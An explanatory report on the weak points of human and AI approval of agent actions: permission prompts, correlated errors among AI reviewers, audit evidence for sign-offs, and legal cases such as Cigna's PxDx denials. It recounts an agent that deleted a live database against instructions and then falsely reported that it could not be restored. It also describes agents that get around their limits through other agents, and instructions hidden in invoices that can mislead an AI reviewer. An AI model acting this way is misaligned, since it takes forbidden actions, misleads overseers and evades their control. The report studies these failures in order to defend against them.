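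Alerts that interrupt a task help people notice problems more than reminders that stay on the screen. In the study by Li and colleagues, a reminder raised the share of people who noticed something wrong from 8.6% to 20%, and an interrupting alert raised it to 25%. The benefit depended on how easy it was to check. The interrupting alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% with an agent that searched the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% with one that handled email. Stronger warnings could also backfire. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing them, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

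This suggests that an alert reading "new supplier, please check carefully" will not help the finance manager much if checking means searching three databases. An alert that shows the bank details on the invoice beside those the procurement team verified should work much better, because the manager can compare the two numbers in seconds.

A recent failure also makes people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues sometimes gave participants code that visibly failed the checks. If the next task contained a hidden defect, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. If a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. These are small counts from 18 people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could explain some of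 that improvement, but the result gives companies a reason to tell approvers what they missed.

Participants spent almost eleven minutes on the tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and under six where they didn't. Some of the extra minutes came after the discovery, because fixing a defect takes time too, so the difference is weak evidence for requiring a minimum reading time. In the same study, people who caught defects spent more of their time not typing, so an approval system that treated mouse movements and keystrokes as signs of attention might penalise its most careful reviewers.

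Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, over time, the more work people hand to an automated system, the less they practise the skills they need to supervise it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, keeping up their skills and adding deliberate friction at important points. These measures are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues base them on research into other kinds of automation and do not test them on people who approve agents' actions.

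### Whether two AI systems miss the same things

The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment did not come from the agent, so the experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer misses the same problems as the agent it reviews. If an agent proposes deleting a database because it wrongly believes the database is a test copy, a reviewer built on a similar model may make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as models improve, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. As AI reviewers improve, the mistakes they still make may therefore increasingly be ones the agent makes too.

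The obvious remedy is to buy the reviewer from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give reason to doubt that this is enough. If one reviewer misses a share *p*₁ of harmful actions and another misses *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, then the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

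Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes were independent, 1% would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, which the study found for pairs from the same model family by one method, 4.2% would. With 0.26, the figure for different families, 3.3% would. So a second reviewer is worth having in either case, and mixing families helps a little.

Even that small benefit was unreliable in the study itself. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. Mixing model families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more. A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore consider how many harmful actions it misses before considering who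 made it.

Judging fixed statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" is much simpler than judging an agent's proposed actions. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work, so the problem could be worse for AI reviewers than the study's figures suggest.

The same formula applies to the table from Anthropic's experiment. People missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, so the joint miss rate would be 9.5% if their mistakes were independent. The actual rate was 10.4%, which gives a correlation of only about 0.09, much lower than between most pairs of models. Because people's mistakes overlap so little with the classifier's, people would be a valuable second check on an AI reviewer if they caught a reasonable share of harmful actions.

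### Judges who approve searches

Hasty approval also happens outside software. American police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home, and the judge is supposed to decide independently whether there are sufficient grounds. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines 33,465 electronic warrant applications that police in Utah submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's system recorded when a judge opened and decided each application.

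Judges approved more than 93% of the warrant applications on the first attempt and more than 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Longer applications received barely more time than short ones. Allowing for length and complexity, the researchers estimate that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

As with permission prompts, the approval rate alone proves little. Police know what judges require, so they may seldom submit weak applications, and the researchers had no independent measure of how many applications deserved refusal. But the researchers read a random sample of approved applications and found some that were unconstitutionally vague or rested on uncorroborated evidence. Judges in the same district differed in approval rate by as much as fifteen or twenty percentage points, and some took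 seven times as long as others. These differences suggest that the outcome sometimes depended on which judge was on duty.

The judges had advantages that Claude Code's users lack. They were legally trained, had no stake in finishing the police officer's task, and knew that a bad decision could put armed officers in the wrong home. They also faced far fewer requests. Utah's judges together received about 32 applications a day, or roughly four per judicial district, usually with one judge on call. They also had other urgent decisions to make during those shifts. Even so, the study suggests that high stakes and few requests are not enough to make people review carefully.

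It also shows that people can slow down. Judges spent a median of almost seven minutes on the applications they refused, more than twice as long as on those they approved. They may have read on because something looked wrong, or writing a refusal may take longer.

### Frequent prompts and rare decisions

Coding tools often show people permission prompts for technical commands with little explanation, and these are close to the worst conditions for human approval. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that an AI reviewer judges these commands better than most people would, and a company that relies on such prompts to prevent harm should probably stop.

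The finance manager's decision about a new supplier differs in almost every respect. The manager may make two such decisions a week, the request can include the evidence, and checking suppliers is part of the job. The manager may also know things the AI reviewer doesn't. None of these studies measures how well people do under such conditions. Yan's results suggest that people do better with a short list of actions they understand, but the warrant study suggests that this may not be enough.

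A well-presented approval request can still fail if it is inaccurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which proposes prompts built around consequences, cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action the user approves differs from the one the agent carries out. If the payment system shows the manager one account number and pays another, the manager can't catch the mismatch by reading carefully. The software has to tie the approval to the exact payment the manager saw.

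A company could test its manager with occasional fake invoices, but rare decisions produce little data. If 20 of the 100 new suppliers the manager sees in a year are fakes and the manager catches 15, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. An AI reviewer can check thousands of old and invented invoices in an afternoon, so the company can measure the AI's error rate on those cases much more precisely. The manager may still be better at unusual invoices, but it could take years to find out.

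## Whether an organisation can prove that a person approved

An auditor might pick the 40,000-euro payment from last year's log and ask the company to show that the finance manager approved it. The log entry alone can't prove this, because a careless click or a script with the manager's password would have left the same entry. The company has to collect further evidence at the moment of approval and know whether its software was still prompting anyone to approve payments.

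### How people drop out of the settings

Organisations often lose human approval without anyone deciding to give it up. According to Anthropic, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By that month, 62% of users had either run the agent without checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A developer may click "don't ask again" to get through one afternoon's work, then forget the rule exists.

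Some of these rules are much broader than they look. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every command that begins with "python", which allows the agent to run any Python program it has just written. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

Claude Code's auto mode ignores broad allow-rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to check each step by hand may therefore get no prompt for Python commands.

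An allow-rule leaves no sign-off for an auditor to examine. The company needs a history of its settings, including who wrote each rule and when, as well as a history of its approvals.

### What an account, a touch or a signature proves

The most basic control is an approver account that the agent can't use. If only the manager's account can release a payment, an approval shows that someone or something used that account. An agent working in the manager's browser, where the manager is already logged in, can also release the payment, and the log will record the manager as the approver.

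Even an approver's name in the log may be weak evidence of who approved. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a page of developer documentation, includes a sample function for approving expenses that stores whatever approver's name the caller supplies. The demonstration's "Approve" button always supplies "admin". Another sample, for actions that need several approvers, checks only that the same user ID doesn't appear twice, so one caller could approve twice by supplying two IDs. The page describes its audit trail as immutable, but the code creates an ordinary database table and doesn't prevent later changes. Developers are supposed to adapt such samples and may check identities elsewhere in their software, but a company that copied them unchanged would have a log with almost no value as evidence.

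Separation of duties requires a second account. The agent proposes the payment, and the software rejects approval from any account that took part in the proposal. Two accounts used to be fair evidence of two people, but one employee can now direct several agents. If the manager tells the agent to pay the new supplier and then approves the payment it proposes, the log shows two accounts even though one person made the decision. The software should record who instructed the agent and treat that person as the proposer. For large payments, the company could also require approval from, for example, two of its three directors, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation.

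A hardware key makes it harder for software to pose as a person. The key is a small device that signs requests with a secret it holds, usually after someone touches it. A passkey does much the same on a phone or laptop. Under the web standard for both, the signed response records whether someone was present and whether the device checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. A script that has stolen the manager's password can't touch the key, but a human assistant who has borrowed the key and knows the PIN can produce a response indistinguishable from the manager's.

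The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "authentication intent" for part of what a touch shows. A login process demonstrates this intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, which makes it harder for malicious software to use someone's key without their knowledge. Under NIST's guidelines, a fingerprint normally counts, but face recognition by a camera normally doesn't on its own, because the person may only have been looking at the screen.

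Authentication intent is only an intention to log in. A manager who touches a security key at 9 a.m. has shown no intention to pay an invoice at 4 p.m., even if the same session is still open. The company can require a new touch for each approval, which shows that someone responded to that particular request. But a person who has to touch a key a hundred times a day will probably do it as automatically as clicking a button.

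### Sole control and payments tied to a payee

The EU's requirement of sole control is about who can use a signing key. Many signers keep their key on a provider's server, and the European technical standard for such services defines two levels of assurance. At the lower level, the server's software ensures that only the authorised signer uses the key. At the higher level, a tamper-resistant module releases the key only after an authorisation that identifies the signer, the key and the documents to sign.

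The higher level is good evidence that nobody signed a different document without the manager's knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that the manager read the document, and it can't rule out that the manager deliberately gave someone else the phone and the PIN. One authorisation can also cover a set of documents, so a single touch might sign 500 invoices.

European payment rules tie an approval more closely to its content. Since September 2019, payment providers have generally had to show a payer authorising an online payment the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. An agent that obtained the manager's approval to send 40,000 euros to one supplier could not use the code to send 41,000 euros or to pay somebody else.

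The rule has exceptions that matter to companies, including one for secure corporate payment processes that regulators have accepted, so a business can't assume that its bank will make this check. The check also doesn't establish whether the payee is the right one. If a manager approves a payment because of a fraudster's convincing invoice, the code will reliably tie that approval to the fraudster's account.

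The same method works for actions other than payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents can do, describes a scheme called SUDP that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation.

### The invoice from proposal to receipt

UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* combine most of these controls in one design. They begin with an accident in July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. According to the slides, the instructions were only words the model could ignore, no person had seen the exact command beforehand, and the agent's own account was the only record.

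Their remedy is to tie approval to "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". In the purchasing example, "get the new supplier paid" is a goal. The company could handle the invoice as follows.

The agent, which holds no payment credentials, prepares a proposal that lists the supplier's legal name, the account number, the amount, the invoice number and the conditions that must still hold when the money goes out. For example, the invoice must be unpaid and the bank details must be the ones the procurement team verified. Software then computes a digest of the proposal and the invoice file, a short code that changes if anyone alters either.

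Next, the software checks whether the supplier exists, whether this agent may propose such a payment, and whether a person must approve it. AWS recommends fixed rules for the last check. A language model that has read the same invoice as the agent might follow a misleading instruction hidden in it and rate the payment as low-risk.

The manager then opens the request in a separate approval application. The screen shows the amount of 40,000 euros, the supplier's name, and the invoice's account number beside the one that procurement verified. It also shows that this is the company's first payment to the supplier, that the invoice matches the purchase order and that the warehouse has not confirmed delivery. All of this comes from the company's records and the proposed payment. The agent's explanation appears below, labelled as the agent's. The manager can approve, refuse or ask a question.

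If the manager approves, the hardware key signs the digest. The approval names the manager, expires after fifteen minutes and contains a single-use number, so nobody can reuse the approval for a second payment.

Just before paying, the payment system recomputes the digest and checks the conditions again. If procurement corrected the supplier's bank details five minutes after the manager approved, the system stops the payment and prepares a new approval request. This check matters more when an approval can stay valid for longer, because more can change before the payment. If the manager never answers, the system doesn't pay.

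Finally, the system records what the bank reports, including the account and the amount, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. The log for the payment might look like this:

| Log entry | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Digest, conditions, name of the employee who instructed the agent | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| Display | Stored copy of the screen and documents | Whether the manager read them |
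| Times | Sent 10:02, opened 10:31, approved 10:37 | What happened in those six minutes |
| Signature | Manager's key, with touch and PIN, over the digest | Whether someone else had the key and PIN |
| Authority | Manager's payment limit and the policy in force that day | Whether the policy was sensible |
| Second check | 10:38, no changes | Changes in anything the conditions don't cover |
| Result | Bank reference, 40,000 euros to the verified account | Whether the goods were worth it |

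A company can easily forget to store a copy of the screen the reviewer saw. AWS advises saving the full context of the decision before notifying the reviewer. This also helps an auditor who checks the approval a year later, when the supplier's record may have changed. The company should keep the log where neither the agent nor the finance department can edit it.

The approval application remains a weakness because the manager can't read a digest. If the application displays one payment and submits the digest of another, the key will sign the wrong payment. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard, reduces this risk for online purchases by having the browser display the payee and amount that the passkey signs, so the merchant's page can't misstate them.

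These measures are worth building for payments to new suppliers, but would be excessive for every file an agent edits. UT Austin's slides require exact approval only for actions at or above the level of sending emails and publishing grades. For irreversible actions such as deleting data, they require either a second person or a closely logged emergency procedure.

### When one agent reports that the manager approved

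Suppose the finance manager writes "fine, go ahead" to the purchasing agent in Slack. The purchasing agent then tells a second agent, which makes payments, that the manager has approved the invoice. The payment agent has received only a report of an approval. The report may be true, but the manager may have been answering a different question, or somebody may have planted the message. The payment agent can't tell which from the words alone.

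The original Slack message isn't much better as proof. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for giving agents their authority through legal documents, describes the legal effect of such an approval as uncertain and its weight as evidence as weaker. "Fine, go ahead" might well count as a signature in the United States, but it doesn't identify a payee or an amount.

Relayed approvals can let an agent get around its limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks another agent that has permission to take it. The second agent assumes the request is legitimate and acts. In a variant, the first agent launches a new agent with the necessary permission and gives it the task. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but nobody with authority has approved the result.

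Model developers can train agents to be careful about reported approvals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. When Claude directs other copies of itself as sub-agents, it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions from someone it works for, and it should treat instructions in a shared email or document the same way. So Claude should weigh a sub-agent's report that the manager approved, but the report doesn't carry the manager's authority.

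Messages from the Claude that directs the work to its sub-agents are harder, because it acts as an operator or user towards them and they have reason to follow its instructions. If it has wrongly concluded that the manager approved a payment, a payment sub-agent may trust it without checking. Askell and colleagues, however, ask for more caution with instructions that unlock an action than with those that make Claude more careful. By that reasoning, an agent could act at once on a relayed message that the manager wants a payment stopped, but should check one that the manager wants it made.

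Software can make this check without relying on any agent's judgment. The payment system itself looks up the manager's signed approval and compares its digest with the proposed payment, so the check works even if the purchasing agent misreports the approval.

The company also has to make sure that the requirement survives each handover. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), each agent in a chain has a value *h* that is 1 if its rules require human approval for the action and 0 if they don't. The value for the whole chain is

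*h* = *h*₁ ∨ *h*₂ ∨ … ∨ *h*ₙ,

where ∨ means "or". A single 1 anywhere makes the whole chain 1, so passing the task to an agent with looser rules can't remove the requirement. The action then waits until the system has evidence of approval. The proof is sound, but it depends on what the system accepts as evidence. If it accepts the purchasing agent's message, every condition holds and the manager still hasn't approved.

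Standing approvals need a similar rule about scope. Under *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent that hands authority to another may narrow the purpose, data, operations or destinations it covers but never widen them, and can pass it on only a limited number of times. If the manager has authorised the purchasing agent to pay twelve named suppliers up to 50,000 euros each, that agent may let the payment agent pay one of them 40,000 euros, but may not add a thirteenth supplier. Withdrawing the approval must also interrupt work already under way, because an agent that checked its authority only at the start might carry on for hours.

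### Bots that approve code

Software teams faced the problem of automated approvals before AI agents became common. On a code-hosting platform such as GitHub, a developer proposes a change, and the project can require someone else's approval before the change takes effect. The platform counts approvals by account, and a bot can have an account, so a script's approval could satisfy a rule meant to involve a second developer. To prevent this, GitHub gave administrators a setting in 2022 that stops its automation service from approving changes.

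GitHub was stricter with its own AI tools. By late 2025 its AI reviewer, Copilot, could comment on a change, but its review didn't count as a required approval. If a developer asked Copilot's coding agent to write a change, that developer's approval didn't count either. GitHub treated the developer as a proposer of the change, so one employee couldn't direct the agent and then provide the required approval for its work. A company can still connect its own bot account and let it approve changes, so an auditor has to check who or what controls each approving account.

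SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software against tampering, distinguishes people from bots. At its highest level for source code, version 1.2, released in late 2025, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised, and a "trusted robot" as automation that the organisation has authorised for defined tasks and that no single person can alter. A robot can therefore do approved work under its own name, but can't count as one of the two people.

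Code review also shows why an approval has to refer to exact content. A developer may approve a ten-line change, and the author or the author's agent may then add another hundred lines. GitHub can cancel the approval automatically when new code arrives, but only if the project has turned that option on. Otherwise, the log shows a genuine approval for a change that now includes a hundred lines the approver never saw.

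### Mandates signed in advance

Someone who sends an agent shopping overnight can't approve the final basket. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, digital records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for the exact goods and price. If not, they sign one beforehand that specifies what the agent may buy and conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A further record shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

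The advance mandate is recorded as a standing approval, so anyone who checks the purchase later can see that the user set limits in advance and didn't review the basket. Merchants and banks can verify the signature and the price limit, but they can't easily tell whether a pair of shoes meets the user's request for "something comfortable for a wedding".

*Toward a Science of Intent* suggests handling such uncertainty with a threshold. The agent acts only if the probability that it has authority for an action reaches the threshold, which rises with the action's severity. The company might require 90% for a purchase of 100 euros and 99% for one of 40,000. An agent that is 95% sure it has authority would then buy the chair but ask the manager about the invoice. This works only if the agent's probabilities are reliable, which the company would need to test on past cases.

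### Evidence that the manager considered the payment

Even a perfect signature does not prove that the manager knew enough about the payment and made a decision about it, as a genuine sign-off requires. In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, warned them that checking for a sign-off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review works.

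Review time is the easiest evidence to collect. AWS recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded, but the time between them can include meetings and lunch, so the company should also log when the reviewer opened the request. Average review times can be misleading because one long review can hide many short ones. If a manager approves nineteen payments in five seconds each and leaves a twentieth open during an hour's lunch, the average is just over three minutes, while the median is five seconds.

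An auditor can learn more from a short review time than from a long one. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that careful reviewers approve within ten seconds 2% of the time, usually because they already know the case, while careless reviewers do so 60% of the time. One nine-second approval then lowers the chance that the reviewer is careful from 50% to 2/(2 + 60), or about 3%. Now suppose that careful reviewers take more than three minutes 50% of the time, and careless reviewers, who sometimes leave the window open, do so 20% of the time. A four-minute review raises the chance from 50% to only 50/(50 + 20), or about 71%.

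If the company announces that it will question approvals made in under ten seconds, some reviewers will wait eleven seconds before clicking. A cluster of approvals just above the limit would reveal this, but a script that approves after a random delay would leave no such cluster.

Refusal rates are even easier to game. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 payment requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10, or 1% of the total. If head office takes low refusal rates as a sign of carelessness and sets a target of 3%, a reviewer can meet it by refusing 30 requests at random. On average, those 30 will include fewer than one of the bad requests. The other refused requests will come back and get approved the next day. An auditor will learn much more from what happened after each refusal, particularly how many requests came back unchanged, than from the rate alone.

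Planted test cases come closer to measuring attention, provided that approving one never triggers a real payment. The result depends on which cases the company plants. Suppose it sends the manager 24 fake invoices in a year. The manager catches all twelve that have an obviously wrong bank account, but only three of the twelve that charge for goods that never arrived, for an overall catch rate of 63%. If nine in ten real frauds are of the harder kind, the manager will catch only about a third of them (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%). The company also has to count refusals of genuine invoices, because a manager who refuses everything would catch every fake.

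A high catch rate on planted cases is evidence that the check was good, but it doesn't prove that a person made it. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so a tester who had secretly let it answer the prompts would have been among the best performers. A company that wants to prove a person made the check may therefore have more reason to be suspicious of a very high score than of a mediocre one.

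A cap on workload can show that the manager had time to review. At six minutes each, a limit of 40 requests a day means four hours of review, which is demanding but possible. But if the finance department bundles ten invoices into each request, the manager can stay within the cap while approving 400 invoices in those four hours, or one every 36 seconds. The company should therefore cap invoices rather than requests. Even then, the cap proves only that careful review was possible, because a manager with only three requests can still click through them quickly.

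Some companies ask approvers to write a reason. That was reasonable evidence when writing one took thought, but an AI system can now produce a plausible, specific reason for every invoice in seconds. Traces that checking leaves outside the approval system are harder to fake, such as a call from the manager's phone to the number procurement holds for the supplier, or an email asking the warehouse about the delivery. Cases where the reviewer changed the outcome are also valuable, because the Amsterdam appeal court wanted to know what Uber's reviewers had contributed. However, a conscientious manager who receives well-prepared invoices may have few such cases.

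An auditor can also pick two approvals at random and question the manager about them the same afternoon. A manager who considered them should be able to explain what they checked and what would have made them refuse. After a month, the same manager might have forgotten, or might reconstruct an answer from the file. Same-day questioning is practical for someone who approves two new suppliers a week, but a developer who answers two hundred permission prompts a day would have trouble explaining any of them, even the ones they had read.

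## What follows when an approval turns out to be hollow

Suppose an auditor asks the finance manager about the 40,000-euro payment, and the manager admits to clicking "approve" without opening the invoice. The admission matters only if somebody can act on it. A human sign-off is enforceable only if someone can detect a hollow one, has standing (a recognised right to complain about it), and can obtain a remedy. A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna shows how hard it can be to meet all three conditions.

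### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by one of its medical directors, Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, claiming the test was not "medically necessary". According to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the same director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

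The claims went through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a medical director signed off on the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

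Before PxDx, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, too little for a patient to hire a lawyer over.

Patients had little chance of detecting the practice, because a letter with a doctor's name on it doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the claim. Few appealed. Cigna expected appeals from only 5% of people denied through PxDx, and PBS cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials insurers issued in 2021. Regulators also saw the letters. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Stipulation and Consent Order* (2022) comes with a recommendation that Cigna move a web link in one type of PxDx letter to avoid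 confusing readers.

An appeal also examines whether the patient needed the care, not whether the first doctor considered the claim. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because no earlier record showed a vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

### What the patients can sue for

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They made three legal claims:

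- Cigna owed them unpaid benefits under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans.
- Cigna breached its fiduciary duty, also under ERISA, because the plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity and software did it instead.
- Cigna violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws, in this case the state's rule that only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary.

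In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 31 March 2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for benefits against Cigna because they hadn't identified plan terms that covered their treatments, but let some of them pursue the other two claims. Cigna had argued that a doctor made each decision because its doctors operated PxDx. Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

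On this theory, patients have to prove only that nobody gave them the review they were promised, not that Cigna should have paid for their treatment. But the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. A ruling at this stage doesn't decide the merits, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains.

The use of PxDx was hard to detect even in court. Three of the six patients lost their standing to bring the surviving claims after a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that none existed for them. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence. The judge ruled that a fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, had brought his state-law claim too late, because the patients' own complaint said that a 2016 letter to him had mentioned PxDx. Cigna denies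 sending that letter. Rentsch's fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depended on actual knowledge, which he may not have had until the ProPublica article appeared.

A patient could prove that the review was hollow and still have to pay the bill. A successful fiduciary claim could lead to an order changing how Cigna handles insurance claims, which Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* distinguishes from payment of the benefits themselves. The patients also want Cigna to give up money it gained through PxDx, but the judge has not decided whether they can get it.

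In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a denial, and that policies based on medical evidence let them work efficiently.

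This defence has some merit, because a doctor may have little left to judge if the policy never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis. But then the policy determines the outcome, and the patients say their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna could have asked employers to change that wording, although California's statute would still have required a clinician.

Cigna also argues that the patients' circumstances differ too much for a single class action. The patients reply that the missing review was the same for everyone. This dispute may matter more than any other in the case, because hardly anyone will sue alone over a few hundred dollars.

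One more patient left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed on 12 August. Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain, and only Dababneh still has the state-law claim. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the patients ask for class status by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond in January. The trial date is 30 November 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) reported in September that a similar suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm was also unresolved nearly three years after it began.

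### Robo-signed foreclosures

Hollow sign-offs are easier to expose when the signer has sworn an oath. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. Banks usually proved their case with an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the loan records, the borrower's default and the amount owed. As defaults rose sharply after 2007, banks and their contractors had small teams sign these affidavits in bulk, which became known as robo-signing.

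One of the cases that exposed it was that of Nicolle Bradbury, who had stopped paying the mortgage on a small house in rural Maine. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working as a volunteer, noticed that Jeffrey Stephan, a "limited signing officer" at GMAC Mortgage, had signed the affidavit against her. Cox questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. Stephan testified that he signed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 documents a month, about one a minute during working hours, without inspecting the attached loan papers or appearing before the notary who certified his signature.

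That September the judge withdrew an earlier ruling against Bradbury, found that GMAC had submitted the affidavit in bad faith, and awarded legal costs. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, other banks halted foreclosures, and the attorneys general of all 50 states began a joint investigation. Some documents were worse than Stephan's, including more than a million mortgage documents on which staff at DocX, a contractor in Georgia, signed other people's names. DocX's founder, Lorraine Brown, was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013.

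Cox could expose the practice because an affidavit is evidence, and the other side may question the person who swore it. The patients who received Cigna's letters had no such opportunity and needed first a leak to journalists, then a lawsuit.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Most of this was relief for borrowers who still had their homes, such as reductions in what they owed. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost homes to foreclosure, roughly $1,480 each. The servicers also agreed that anyone signing an affidavit must have personal knowledge based on a review of the records. An independent monitor checked their compliance, and a court could impose penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, or up to $5 million for some repeated violations.

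The settlement did not reverse the foreclosures. One defense of this is that most of the borrowers had defaulted, so a careful employee would usually have signed the same affidavit. But careful checking would have caught some mistakes about who owned the loan or how much the borrower owed, and a $1,480 payment does little for a family that lost its home through such a mistake.

### Executives who certify accounts

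The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, puts the signers themselves at risk. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must certify with every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. They may delegate nearly all the accounting, but securities rules forbid them to have someone else sign the certification under a power of attorney.

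An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful. Because these penalties require knowledge, they do little to deter hollow approval, since an executive who never opened the report may not know that it is false. The required statement that the executive has reviewed the report helps, because it is untrue if the executive didn't read the report, even if the accounts contain no errors.

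Knowledge is hard to prove, as prosecutors found when they charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with certifying false accounts. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but the defence argued that they had hidden it from Scrushy, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

Under another part of the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission can make both executives repay a year's bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that this applies even if the misconduct was someone else's. Because ignorance doesn't protect their bonuses, both executives have a reason to find out whether the finance department's approvals are real.

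### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | Who can seek it | Main limitation | Does it reach a breach of mere company policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the decision | The person affected | The organisation can often make the same decision again | Rarely |
| Damages or repayment | Someone who suffered a loss | The person usually has to show that a real review would have prevented it | Only if a contract or other legal duty makes the policy binding |
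| An order to change the process | The person affected or a regulator | It may not compensate anyone | On the same condition |
| Fines | A regulator or prosecutor | The money usually goes to the state | Only if the law requires the control |
| Professional discipline | A licensing body | It applies only to members of the profession | Sometimes, if the conduct was dishonest or careless |
| A deception claim | A consumer regulator, sometimes customers | Someone must have made a misleading claim to the public | Yes, if the company advertised the policy |
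| Workplace discipline | The employer | The employer may have caused the problem | Yes |

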